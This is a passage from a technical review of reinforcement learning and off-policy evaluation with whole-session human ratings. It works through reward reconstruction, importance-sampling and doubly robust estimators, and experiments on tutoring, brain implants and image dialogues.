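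Ni and Lai simulated 6,000 episodes with 20 flipped labels and four kinds of attack. Their method's total shortfall was about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all labels equally. A third version, which treated all labels as honest, sometimes had a smaller shortfall than either. But when the attacker flipped 80 labels, its range of plausible rewards excluded the true reward at some point in every trial.

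## Recovering step rewards from one final score

A student who rates only the whole session gives the designers one number for twelve problems, but many methods for training or evaluating a tutor need a reward for every action. Gao and colleagues therefore reconstruct the missing immediate human rewards from the final scores, then use them in existing methods as if they were observed rewards. Reconstruction is difficult because many different sequences of step rewards add up to the same human return.

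### What totals reveal

A score of 2 for two hints could be the sum of rewards of 2 and 0, in either order. Designers who don't know which rewards are possible also can't rule out 1 and 1, or −5 and 7.

Comparing scores from different kinds of session narrows down the possible step rewards. In the tutoring example, with γ = 1, the mean score is 2.4 for two hints, 2.2 for one hint and one solution in either order, and 2.0 for two solutions. If an action earns the same on average at both problems, a hint must be worth 1.2 and a solution 1.0. But if the tutor always gave a hint and then a solution, every session would have a mean score of 2.2, and the records would fit 0.2 and 2.0 just as well as 1.2 and 1.0, no matter how many were collected.

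Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, turn this reasoning into a regression. Let n_k(s,a) be the number of times action a occurred in state s during session k, and let G_k be the session's score. Their estimate is the set of step rewards r(s,a) that minimises

Σ_k [G_k − Σ_(s,a) n_k(s,a) r(s,a)]² + λ Σ_(s,a) r(s,a)²

The first part measures how far the predicted totals are from the actual scores. The second part, weighted by a small λ, favours small rewards, so there is a single answer even when many fit the data. If γ is below 1, an action at step t counts as γ^t instead of 1.

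Designers need more sessions to estimate step rewards when they see only each session's total. Suppose a tutor flips a coin at each of twelve problems to choose between a hint and a solution, and designers want to estimate the 0.2 gap in average reward between the two with a standard error of 0.1. If hints succeed independently, they need about 16 sessions when they see every reward and 192 when they see only the totals. If each student's taste for hints is fixed throughout the session, they need about 104 and 1,400 sessions. Longer sessions don't reduce the 192, because each extra hint also adds noise to the total.

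A compromise is to ask for a score several times per session. A rating after every fourth problem would cut the 192 sessions to 64. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies this kind of feedback, whereas earlier theory mostly covered problems small enough to list every state. Efroni and colleagues point out that people who are asked for ratings more often may become impatient and rate more harshly.

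Totals can determine a policy's value without determining the step rewards. Suppose the value of a hint may differ between the two problems. Then adding 0.5 to the rewards for both actions at the first problem and subtracting 0.5 from both at the second leaves every total and every policy's value unchanged, because every session contains both problems.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves more generally that step rewards fitted to totals predict a new policy's value well if the records contain enough examples of each state and action the policy would reach. The records need not contain the policy's whole sequences of actions, which would be a far stricter requirement.

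The theorem assumes the data come from one policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, so it may not hold for pooled records. Suppose half the sessions come from a tutor that always gives hints and half from one that always shows solutions. Every action then appears at every problem, but if the two problems can differ, the mean scores of 2.4 and 2.0 do not determine the value of a hint followed by a solution. The tutoring records of Gao and colleagues combine four years in which the tutor followed different policies, although probably none as rigid as these.

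Training doesn't always require the true step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can take their place. For the tutor that flips a coin, a hint has an advantage of 0.1 and a solution −0.1, so hints still rank above solutions, as they do with 1.2 and 1.0. Designers can estimate advantages for a language model by restarting it many times from the same point in a proof, but they can't restart a student mid-lesson in this way.

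All these results depend on the score being a sum. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compare sums with a score that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. For sums of T step rewards between 0 and 1, the number of recorded sessions needed to come within ε of the best policy is of order T⁴/ε², which is T times as many as when the step rewards are visible. For the all-or-nothing score, any method may need on the order of 2^T sessions, because a session with one mistake scores the same as one where every step fails. That is about 4,000 sessions for 12 steps and far too many to collect for 300. Ren and Xie also describe scores between these extremes that are not sums but remain learnable.

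### Rescale and fusion

The simplest way to fill in the missing rewards is to give the last action the whole score and every other action 0. Gao and colleagues call this the rescale approach. Because discounting shrinks later rewards, the last one has to be

r^H_(T−1) = G^H / γ^(T−1)

With γ = 0.99 and 300 steps, this is about 20 times the score.

In the example, a hint followed by a solution may score 3. Rescaling turns this into rewards of 0 and 3, although a solution always earns 1. The total is correct, but the solution's reward now depends on whether the hint worked. An algorithm that learns action values from such data also has to pass information back from the final step to all the earlier ones, which is difficult with a small, fixed set of records.

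The second approach, fusion, uses the environmental reward at every step and adds whatever is left over to the last one:

r^H_(T−1) = r_(T−1) + (G^H − G) / γ^(T−1)

Here G is the environmental return. If the designers' formula gives 1 for a hint and 0 for a solution, the same session now has rewards of 1 and 2.

Fusion makes sense if the environmental rewards are a good guide to the human ones and use a similar scale. In the real tutoring system, neither condition holds. The correlation between environmental and human returns was weak in all five years. A student who solves eight of the twelve problems has an undiscounted environmental return of 8, while the exam gain can't exceed 1, so fusion subtracts at least 7 from the reward for the last problem. The brain implant has the opposite mismatch, because its environmental rewards are all penalties and its human returns are all positive.

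### Reconstruction with a latent model

Gao and colleagues propose training a model to summarise each session so far, then using the summaries to choose step rewards.

The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data into a short list of numbers and rebuild the data from it. The encoder, q, combines the previous summary z_(t−1), the previous action and the new state into a distribution over the next summary z_t. The decoder, p, predicts the state s_t and the environmental reward r_(t−1) from z_t, and predicts the human return from the last summary, z_T. Training maximises the average, over the encoder's draws of z, of

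log p(G^H|z_T) + Σ_t log p(s_t|z_t) + Σ_t log p(r_(t−1)|z_t) − KL(q(z_0|s_0) ‖ p(z_0)) − Σ_t KL(q(z_t|z_(t−1),a_(t−1),s_t) ‖ p(z_t|z_(t−1),a_(t−1)))

The three log terms are high when the decoder assigns high probability to the actual score, states and environmental rewards. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. At the start of a session, it keeps the summary close to a fixed reference distribution. At later steps, it compares the encoder's summary, which uses the new state, with a prediction from the previous summary and action alone. This favours summaries that change predictably.

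The environmental rewards influence the summaries but don't need to correlate with the human return, because separate parts of the decoder predict the two.

To choose the step rewards, Gao and colleagues use a bidirectional long short-term memory network, which reads a sequence both forwards and backwards. It receives the whole trajectory and its final score, and outputs an estimate r̂_t for every step. Reading backwards is useful because a hint may look better once the student has solved the next problem without one. The network maximises

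(1/N) Σ_i [ log p(Σ_t γ^t r̂_t = G_i) − C Σ_t L_t ]

where the penalty at step t is

L_t = −Σ_(j∈J) log p(r̂_t = (1 − γ) G_j)

N is the number of recorded sessions and G_i is the human return of session i. The first log term is high when the estimated step rewards, after discounting, add up to the session's score. This match is strongly preferred but not required, so the total can be slightly off.

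The penalty encourages similar moments to have similar rewards. J is a set of nearest neighbours, the recorded steps whose summaries are closest to z_t, and G_j is the final score of the session that contains neighbour j. The penalty grows as r̂_t moves away from (1 − γ) G_j, and the constant C sets its weight relative to the term for the total. If p is a normal distribution with a fixed variance, the objective amounts to minimising squared errors for the total and for each neighbour.

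### Where the penalty goes wrong

The network learns little about hints and solutions from the requirement that rewards add up to the score. Since it receives the score as an input, it can meet the requirement by dividing the score equally among the steps. The regression of Efroni and colleagues separates hints from solutions because it has to give a hint in a particular state the same reward in every session. Here, that separation has to come mostly from the penalty.

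Its target, (1 − γ) G_j, is the constant reward whose discounted sum is G_j in an endless episode. In an episode of T steps, the equal reward that adds up to G_j is larger:

c = G_j (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^T)

| γ | Steps | Equal step reward | Penalty's target | Share of the score that the targets add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 0.0105 G | 0.01 G | 95% |
| 0.99 | 12 | 0.088 G | 0.01 G | 11% |
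| 0.9 | 12 | 0.139 G | 0.1 G | 72% |

The target therefore suits the long sessions with the brain implant but not twelve tutoring problems with γ close to 1. For the tutoring problems, a strong penalty makes the step rewards add up to much less than the score. With a weak penalty they add up to the score, but the neighbours don't affect how 89% of it is divided among the steps. If the errors are squared and the network can adjust each step freely, it spreads this 89% almost evenly. Using the formula for c as the target would remove the mismatch.

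Even the corrected target understates the effect of each action, because it is a share of the neighbours' final scores and not an estimate of their step rewards. When a tutor flips a coin at each of twelve problems to choose between a hint and a solution, sessions that begin with a hint score 0.2 more on average than sessions that begin with a solution. The first action accounts for the whole difference, but the target credits it with only a twelfth, about 0.017.

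The formula, as Gao and colleagues write it, also ignores action a_t when finding neighbours, because it compares z_t, which the encoder computes before the action. Two students who look alike at the first problem then have the same neighbours, even if one gets a hint and the other a solution. Comparing z_(t+1) would take the action into account.

Gao and colleagues justify the penalty with maps of the summaries, on which points from policies with similar human returns tend to lie close together. This supports a link between summaries and final scores, but not between summaries and step rewards, which nobody observed. The better argument for the method is that predictions based on its rewards were mostly more accurate than those based on rescale or fusion.

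At best, the reconstruction gives plausible values for the steps of each session, but it does not recover the human reward distribution R^H(r|s,a). Suppose a session has two hints that succeed independently, each earning 2 or 0, and the method splits the score equally. It will sometimes assign each hint a reward of 1, which no hint ever earns. The mean is still 1.2, but the variance is 0.48 instead of 0.96. With twelve hints per session, it would be 0.08. Designers who treated these values as draws from R^H would greatly underestimate how much students' reactions vary. The equal split is exactly right for students with fixed tastes, because all the hints in a session earn the same reward.

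### HOPE

The method in *HOPE*, which treats the person's true state as hidden, is simpler. Gao and colleagues start by training a network f(o,a) to predict a reward from the observation o and the action a. Training minimises

(1/N) Σ_i [G_i − Σ_t γ^(t−1) f(o_t,a_t)]²

where t now starts at 1. This is the regression from earlier with a neural network in place of a table. The network doesn't see the final score, so it must give the same observation and action the same reward in every session.

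HOPE tries to correct for hidden differences between people at "critical observations", where the values of the best and worst actions differ by more than a chosen threshold. It finds the sessions with the most similar observations and actions overall, picks the most similar moment in each, and replaces the original estimate with the average of the fitted rewards at those moments. Because HOPE averages step rewards instead of final scores, it avoids the problem with (1 − γ).

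However, the neighbouring moments may involve different actions. If half of a hint's neighbours are solutions, averaging lowers its estimate from 1.2 to 1.1, and it likewise raises a solution's estimate from 1.0 to 1.1 if half of its neighbours are hints. Averaging can therefore erase the difference between actions where the choice matters most. The averaged rewards may also no longer add up to the session's score.

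Results from a university tutoring system are consistent with this concern. The best of four policies produced an average learning gain of 0.167, and HOPE's estimate was 0.176. When Gao and colleagues averaged over neighbours at every observation instead of only the critical ones, the estimate fell to 0.021. When they used randomly chosen neighbours at the critical observations, it was 0.140, which suggests that the initial regression accounted for much of the accuracy. When they skipped the regression and treated the score as a single reward at the end, the estimate was 0.094. These figures come from one policy in one semester, so they are weak evidence about which parts of the method would matter elsewhere.

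The theoretical bound mentioned in the abstract is that the estimate lies between 0 and 1 if the returns are scaled to that range. This doesn't limit the error, since a method that always answered 0.5 would also satisfy it. The paper also proves that the estimate converges as the number of sessions grows, but the proof concerns returns built from the reconstructed rewards, so errors in those rewards can remain.

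### Learning from ratings of whole episodes

Designers who can keep running new sessions may not need to recover the step rewards. REINFORCE still works, on average, if the final score replaces the return after each action. But Efroni and colleagues warn that it can need exponentially many sessions when good behaviour is hard to find by chance. Their own algorithm uses the regression to choose what to try next. Before each session, it draws a set of step rewards that fits the scores so far, with more variation where the rewards are less certain, and plans as if these rewards were correct. Its regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy, grows with the square root of the number of sessions.

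This algorithm still assumes that the score is a sum. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, drop that assumption and let a person mark each whole episode as good or bad. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the idea to ratings with K levels, from 0 to K − 1. In their model, the probability of rating i for trajectory τ is

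P(y = i) = exp(w_i·φ(τ)) / Σ_j exp(w_j·φ(τ))

Here φ(τ) is a list of features of the whole episode, which the designers choose, and w_i is an unknown list of weights for rating i. For a three-level rating, if the products w_i·φ(τ) are 0, 1 and 2, the ratings have probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, and the expected rating is 1.58.

The agent maximises this expected rating. Because the features describe the entire episode, they can include its worst or last minute. But the model does not show which step led to the rating, and the best policy may need a memory of earlier steps.

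After each episode, the algorithm finds the weights that make all the ratings so far most probable. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted rating and follows the policy with the highest total, so it tries promising behaviour that it knows little about. Elahi and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, they find that the regret after N episodes is at most

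(32 K e^(8B) / λ) √(½ (log K + 2B)² N log(12N/δ)) + 4K √(N log(18N log N / δ))

B is an upper limit on the overall size of the weights, and λ measures how well the recorded episodes determine them. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows like √N, as in the binary case.

However, λ as the paper defines it is always zero, which makes the bound infinite. Adding the same vector to every w_i leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can fully determine the weights. Designers can solve this by fixing the weights for one rating at zero.

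The constants are still so large that, with K = 4, B = 1 and λ = 1, the bound drops below the largest possible regret only after more than a trillion episodes. Setting B = 1 also means that no rating is ever more than 1.65 times as likely as another. Modeling people with clear opinions would require a larger B, which would make the constants even larger. The theorem's growth rate is useful, but the theorem can't be used to predict how many ratings a real system needs.

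Elahi and colleagues tested a practical version that uses a much smaller bonus and searches only for policies without memory. An agent had 50 steps to collect three coins on an 8×8 grid and reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous square. Each move went in the intended direction 91% of the time. Simulated raters scored each episode on a scale of four or six levels, giving higher ratings for more coins and the highest for collecting all three and reaching the goal. Over 20 runs of 6,000 episodes each, the agent learned to earn high ratings on both scales.

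The simulations tested robustness by replacing a share of the ratings with levels chosen uniformly at random. More noise slowed learning. This kind of noise is easy to overcome because it moves every expected rating towards the middle of the scale without changing their order. With four levels from 0 to 3 and 10% noise, an episode worth 3 has an expected rating of 2.85 and an episode worth 0 has one of 0.15. The simulations did not include systematic errors, such as a rater always overlooking the dangerous square.

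## Estimating how people would rate an untried policy

Algorithms that learn from final scores have to keep running new sessions, and in a classroom or clinic, some of those sessions will go badly for real students or patients. Standard deep reinforcement learning can need millions of interactions, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) adds that testing policies live raises ethical concerns in both settings.

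Testing is slow even for policies that pass a safety check. Gao and colleagues tested six policies on each patient with a brain implant. Each policy took more than 100 minutes to test, which added up to over ten hours per patient. A tutoring policy takes a semester to test, and no student can take the course again as if for the first time.

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates the value of a target policy from existing records of sessions that ran under a different policy, called the behaviour policy. Here the value is the expected human return, so the estimate predicts how people would rate a policy that none of them has encountered.

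OPE is easiest when data are plentiful and each decision can be treated separately. Schmucker, Shah and Mitchell (2025) used records from one million students to assess 43,000 ways of helping a student who has just answered a question wrongly, such as alternative hints, and treated each question as a separate choice. A session of 12 problems is much harder to evaluate, because the target policy may differ from the recorded one at every problem.

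### Weighting the recorded sessions

Suppose the recorded tutor flipped a fair coin at each of two problems to choose between a hint and a solution, and the designers want to know the value of always giving hints. The true value is 2.4. A quarter of the recorded sessions contain two hints, so importance sampling counts each of those sessions four times and ignores the rest.

In general, let b(a|s) be the behaviour policy and π(a|s) the target policy. The weight up to step t is

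ρ_t = [π(a_0|s_0) / b(a_0|s_0)] × … × [π(a_t|s_t) / b(a_t|s_t)]

With N recorded sessions, the importance-sampling estimate is

V̂_IS = (1/N) Σ_i ρ_(T−1) G^H

where the weight and the human return both belong to session i. The estimate is correct on average if the weights are right and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy would take. It needs only the final score, so designers can use it without reconstructing any step rewards.

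Its weakness is high variance. In the example, the estimate from a single session is 0 three-quarters of the time and 0, 8 or 16 otherwise, with a variance of 24.96. With 12 problems, only one session in 4,096 would consist entirely of hints. Gao and colleagues had 1,148 sessions from their tutoring system. A record of that size would have a 76% chance of containing no all-hint session, in which case the estimate would be 0.

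Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance by weighting each reward separately. Later actions cannot affect a reward that the student has already given, so the reward at step t needs only the weight up to that step:

V̂_PD = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t ρ_t r^H_t

A first hint now counts twice whatever the tutor did next, and a second hint still counts four times if it followed another hint. The average is again 2.4, but the variance falls to 14.40. To get a standard error of 0.1, designers would need 1,440 recorded sessions, compared with 2,496 for the whole-score method. They would need 192 if they could run the target policy.

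Both methods' estimates still average 2.4 if students have fixed tastes that the recorded tutor could not see. The variances rise to 32.64 and 18.24 because the two rewards in a session are then either both high or both low.

### Adding a model of values

Doubly robust estimation starts from the per-decision estimate and uses predicted values to cancel some of its noise:

V̂_DR = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t [ρ_t r^H_t − ρ_t Q(s_t,a_t) + ρ_(t−1) V(s_t)]

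Q and V are estimates of the target policy's action values and state values, and ρ_(−1) is 1. (A misprint in the paper by Gao and colleagues multiplies Q by an extra reward.) If Q and V are exactly right, the variance in the example drops to 5.76.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the weights or the values are correct. If the weights are correct, the terms in Q and V cancel on average, so a poor value model adds noise but no bias. If the values are correct, the weights multiply only prediction errors that average zero, so wrong weights add no bias. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proves this property for single decisions. If both the weights and the values are wrong, the estimate can be biased.

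Distribution correction avoids multiplying weights along the session. It asks how often each state and action would come up under the target policy, compared with how often they appear in the records:

V̂_DC = (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) × average of [d^π(s,a) / d^b(s,a)] r^H

The average runs over all recorded steps. Here d^b(s,a) is the share of recorded steps with state s and action a, and d^π(s,a) is the corresponding discounted share under the target policy. The first factor turns an average reward per step into a return. In the example, each hint has a ratio of 2 and each solution a ratio of 0. If the designers know these ratios, the variance is 6.72. In practice they have to estimate the ratios, and the DICE family of methods was developed to do this.

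Fitted Q-evaluation drops the weights altogether. It chooses the function Q that minimises the average of

[Q(s_t,a_t) − y_t]², where y_t = r^H_t + γ Σ_a' π(a'|s_(t+1)) Q(s_(t+1),a')

The target y_t uses the actions that the target policy would take next. Q-learning would use the best action instead, which would give the value of a different policy. The final estimate is the average of Σ_a π(a|s_0) Q(s_0,a) over the starting states. In the example, the learned value of a hint is 1.2 at the second problem and 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 at the first. With many sessions, the variance of the estimate is about 3.84/N, the lowest of the five. But the estimate relies completely on Q, so it will be wrong if the model fits badly, and more data may not correct it.

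### What the variance result covers

Gao and colleagues prove that per-decision importance sampling has a variance no higher than that of the whole-score method. Their proposition makes two assumptions:

1. The expected human reward at every step is at least 0.
2. For any step t and any later point k in a session, the weight ρ_k correlates positively with the weighted reward r^H_t ρ_k.

Gao and colleagues argue that ratings are usually positive, which satisfies the first assumption. Exam gains fit this assumption less well because some students do worse on the second exam. The second assumption is most likely to hold when the target policy mostly avoids situations with low returns. Gao and colleagues think this is reasonable because clinicians and course staff screen out risky policies before any are tested. Both assumptions hold in the hint example.

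The proposition applies to true step rewards, but the designers have only reconstructed ones. These can bias the estimate even if they add up to the right total in every session.

Suppose the designers split each score equally between the two problems. The first problem's half depends on the second action, because a hint followed by a hint scores 2.4 on average and a hint followed by a solution scores 2.2. But the per-decision method weights this half by the first action only, so it averages over both of the coin-flipping tutor's possible second actions and gives 1.15. The second problem's half has the full weight and averages 1.2, so the estimate averages 2.35.

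More data would not remove this bias of 0.05. But the equal split reduces the variance to 13.21, so its mean squared error is lower than that of the whole-score method until the designers have about 4,700 sessions. With only a few hundred patients or students, accepting a small bias can therefore give a more accurate estimate.

The other estimators have a similar problem, and some also fail with the rescale approach, which assigns the whole score to the last action.

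| Estimator | Variance × number of sessions, true step rewards | Average with rescale | Average with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-score importance sampling | 24.96 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 14.40 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| Doubly robust | 5.76 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| Distribution correction | 6.72 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | about 3.84 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Distribution correction and fitted Q-evaluation work one step at a time. If the state at the second problem does not record the first action, they cannot attribute any of the score to that action. Adding earlier actions to the state would correct the rescale column but not the equal split.

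The error grows with session length. With 12 problems, always giving hints has a value of 14.4 and flipping a coin has a value of 13.2. With equal splits, the per-decision method's estimates would average 13.85, and those from fitted Q-evaluation would average 13.3. Fitted Q-evaluation would therefore miss eleven-twelfths of the difference between the policies. Gao and colleagues' reconstruction network can produce nearly equal splits, so experiments are needed to show whether it helps.

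### Four patients with a brain implant

In the first experiment, a policy adjusted the strength of the implant's electrical stimulation every two seconds. Half of the human return was the patient's rating, and the rest came from motor measurements.

Each patient had six target policies, five produced by reinforcement learning and one that always used the weakest permitted stimulation. The records came from a random controller, a conventional controller tuned by clinicians and engineers, and early learned policies. Most of the early policies earned no more than 60% of the target policies' average return, so the estimators had to predict good sessions using records of largely mediocre ones.

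Environmental returns would have been a poor substitute for human returns. Two of the third patient's policies had similar environmental returns, −79 and −81, but their human returns were 164 and 69 on the paper's scale, the second-best and worst of the six.

Gao and colleagues measured each estimate's absolute error and the rank correlation between estimated and actual values, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. They also measured regret, which is how far the value of the policy with the highest estimate falls below the best policy's value, as a fraction of the latter. The table gives averages over the four patients. Each cell lists the results for reconstructed rewards, the rescale approach and the fusion approach, which starts from the environmental rewards.

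| Estimator | Error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.29 / 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.13 |
| Doubly robust | 0.21 / 1.12 / 2.05 | 0.73 / 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.11 |
| Distribution correction | 0.89 / 2.28 / 2.73 | 0.76 / 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.05 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.34 / 0.76 / 1.83 | 0.69 / 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.05 |

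Reconstruction clearly improved the average errors and rankings, but distribution correction was sometimes much less accurate with reconstructed rewards than with rescale or fusion. For patient 1 (the paper counts from 0), its error was 0.87 with reconstruction, 0.45 with rescale and 0.47 with fusion. For patient 3, its error was 1.03 with reconstruction and 0.41 with fusion.

Reconstruction made little difference to regret, partly because several policies were almost equally good. For two of the patients, five of the six policies had human returns within 5% of each other, so any method that avoided the one bad policy would have had low regret. The better estimates would have been of little use to a clinic that only wants to pick a good policy, but more useful to one that has to justify a trial by predicting its outcome.

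### Students and a simulated dialogue

The tutoring experiment had more people but fewer policies. Gao and colleagues used records from 1,148 students over four years to predict the exam gains of 140 students in the fifth year, who worked under four target policies. One policy chose actions at random, and the other three came from reinforcement learning. The cells again list reconstruction, rescale and fusion.

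| Estimator | Error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.57 / 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.36 |
| Doubly robust | 0.86 / 1.03 / 1.03 | 0.53 / 0.40 / 0.33 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.41 |
| Distribution correction | 1.01 / 2.33 / 3.19 | 0.53 / 0.33 / 0.47 | 0.37 / 0.45 / 0.55 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.59 / 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.47 / 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.36 |

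Reconstruction reduced the error and improved the ranking for every estimator, but it often failed to find the best policy. With three of the four estimators, the chosen policy's average gain was 41% below the best one's. Importance sampling had slightly lower regret with either of the simpler approaches than with reconstruction.

With only four policies, a good estimated ranking can still lead to a poor choice. Swapping two neighbours in the true ranking gives a correlation of 0.8, but if those are the top two, the designers deploy the second-best policy, which may be much worse than the best.

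Gao and colleagues got the lowest regret, 0.28, by using the latent model they train before reconstruction to predict human returns directly. Its error was 1.00, and its regret varied widely between training runs. The small sample also limits the comparison, because with 140 students and four policies, each policy's "true" value is an average over roughly 35 people. The errors are also large if they are on the same scale as the exam gain, which cannot exceed 1.

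In the third experiment, which involved no people, a language model saw the caption of an image and asked questions about the image. The environmental reward penalised each turn, with an extra penalty for uninformative questions. In place of the human return, a separate model measured how much the dialogue helped to pick out the right image from a set. Five policies of low to middling quality produced the records, and the estimators were used to evaluate eight others.

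When importance sampling used reconstruction instead of rescale, its error rose from 0.40 to 0.56, but its rank correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.64 and its regret fell from 0.08 to 0. Distribution correction's estimates were the closest to the truth in the experiment, with an error of 0.11, but their rank correlation was only 0.06, which made them almost useless for ordering the policies.

With reconstructed rewards, the doubly robust method had the smallest error for the patients, importance sampling for the students and distribution correction for the dialogues. Designers with a new application cannot run this comparison, because it requires the true values they are trying to avoid measuring. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Liu et al. (2025) propose a way to choose between estimates without the true values. They report promising results on a simulated hopping robot, where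 researchers can always run more trials to check the choice, which they cannot always do with patients.

### Choosing a policy for each new student

The policy with the best average may be wrong for a particular student. In the running example, the best fixed policy averages 2.4, but a tutor that knew each student's taste at the start would average 3.2. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents First-Glance Off-Policy Selection (FPS), which is meant to capture some of this gain by using a newcomer's first recorded activity.

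FPS first sorts past students into groups by their initial logs. For each group and each candidate policy, it then estimates the improvement over the behaviour policy:

D̂ = (1/n) Σ_i (ρ_i G_i − G_i)

Here n is the number of students in the group, and ρ_i is the weight for student i's whole session. A new student receives the policy with the highest D̂ for the group they most resemble.

Smaller groups make importance sampling even noisier. FPS therefore trains a variational autoencoder, the kind of model used for reconstruction above, to generate synthetic sessions for each group. The synthetic sessions help only if the model describes the group well. The smallest group had 24 past students, too few to provide much evidence about most sequences of 12 actions, so its estimates must have depended heavily on the synthetic data.

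The method found four groups of students in the tutoring records. Two contained most of the students and had made small gains in earlier semesters. Students in the third rushed from question to question, and those in the fourth overused hints and still made many mistakes. Both of these last two groups had negative gains on average.

| Group | Past students | New students | Gain under the policy FPS chose | 95% interval |
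|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 345 | 30 | 17.7 | −1.7 to 37.1 |
| 2 | 678 | 92 | 13.6 | −5.2 to 32.4 |
| 3 | 101 | 12 | 24.0 | 10.2 to 37.7 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 31.7 | 10.1 to 53.3 |

According to the paper, FPS improved gains by 208% over the lecturers' policy and by 136% over the best results of existing selection methods. FPS only matched those best results in the first two groups. Its advantage over existing methods comes from groups 3 and 4, which had a total of 18 new students. The policies that existing methods chose for these groups led to average gains of −11.7 and −19.9.

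For fairness, the university had the system assign each student one of the four policies at random instead of letting FPS choose. The researchers then looked at how students fared under the policy that FPS would have picked. Random assignment prevented keen students from choosing the better tutor, which would have biased the comparison. But on average, only three students in group 3 and one or two in group 4 would have received any given policy. The results are a good reason to run a larger trial, but the percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts.

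A simulation of sepsis treatment tested the grouping with more data and no synthetic sessions. Some simulated patients had unrecorded illnesses that made antibiotics less effective. The policies that FPS chose had the highest average return at all three sample sizes, but the lead was large only with 5,000 recorded patients (0.149 versus 0.123 for the best alternative). The returns were 0.132 and 0.129 with 2,500 patients, and 0.130 and 0.129 with 10,000. FPS's value estimates were at least as accurate as those of the other methods at every sample size.

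FPS selects a policy before the first problem, when the least information about the student is available. A tutor that reacts to the student does better in the running example, where switching to solutions after a failed hint raises the average from 2.4 to 2.8. *Behavior-Aware Off-Policy Selection in High-Stake Human-Centric Environments* (NeurIPS 2025) introduces an adaptive method called HBO, which infers a person's hidden characteristics from their behaviour and estimates when and how to intervene. In tests on tutoring and sepsis treatment, HBO significantly improved course outcomes and survival.

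### When hidden context influenced the recorded choices

Hidden tastes did not bias importance sampling in the example because the recorded tutor chose by coin flip. A human teacher might notice which students like hints and give those students more of them. Hidden tastes would then affect both the action and the reward, which statisticians call confounding.

Suppose the teacher gives a hint with probability 0.8 to students who like hints and 0.2 to the others. The records don't show which students like hints, so the designers know only that hints make up 56% of the actions. If they use 0.56 as the probability of a hint at each problem, the whole-score estimate for two hints is 4.90, even though no session can score more than 4. If they let the probability of a second hint depend on the first action, the estimate is 3.84. The correct value is still 2.4, because a policy that always gives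 hints also gives them to students who dislike them.

Even without confounding, conditioning on history can reduce the error of importance sampling. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, by Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, explains why this can happen when the true behaviour policy depends only on the current state. But conditioning on history cannot remove confounding if the history reveals only part of what the teacher knew.

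*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of confounded decisions. The teacher's records illustrate the mechanism. Students who like hints outnumber the others by 1.5 to 1 overall, but by 6 to 1 among sessions with one hint, and each further hint multiplies the ratio by four. After 12 hints, almost every student left in the sample likes them.

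Hidden context does less damage if it influences only one decision. If the teacher chooses the first action and coin flips determine the rest, the ratio stays at 6 to 1 however long the session is. Namkoong and colleagues think many real problems have this form. In their main example, emergency doctors decide whether to give a sepsis patient antibiotics, based partly on unrecorded conditions. The care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

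When a hidden factor may have affected a decision in the data, designers can calculate the worst value the target policy could have, given a limit on how strong that effect was. By relaxing the limit step by step, they can find how much confounding would overturn a comparison between two policies. In simulations of sepsis care and of support for autistic children, these bounds were narrow enough to be informative. The right limit cannot be estimated from the data, so somebody who knows how doctors or teachers make the decision has to judge it.

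Tennenholtz, Shalit and Mannor (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, try to recover the missing information. They describe a doctor who prescribes a drug mainly to wealthier patients, who tend to recover better whatever they take. A simple analysis would attribute the effects of wealth to the drug. To correct for this, they use observations from before and after each decision as two noisy measurements of the hidden state. For instance, a student's behaviour before a hint and their behaviour after it may both reflect the same taste.

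With enough such information, the method gives the correct value without anyone observing the hidden state. It needs at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and the earlier observation must help predict the later one. It fails if the hidden state changes completely at random between steps, because the past then gives no information about the present. Tennenholtz and colleagues also warn that the calculation inverts large tables of estimated probabilities, which can magnify small errors or require very large samples. They reduce this problem with a second model that separates the hidden variables from the observed ones.

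Confounding is less likely in the experiments of Gao and colleagues than in ordinary hospital records, because software chose the actions from recorded signals. However, their tutoring data combine several years with different policies. If one year's students were stronger and also received more hints, the year would confound the estimates unless the designers included it in the state.

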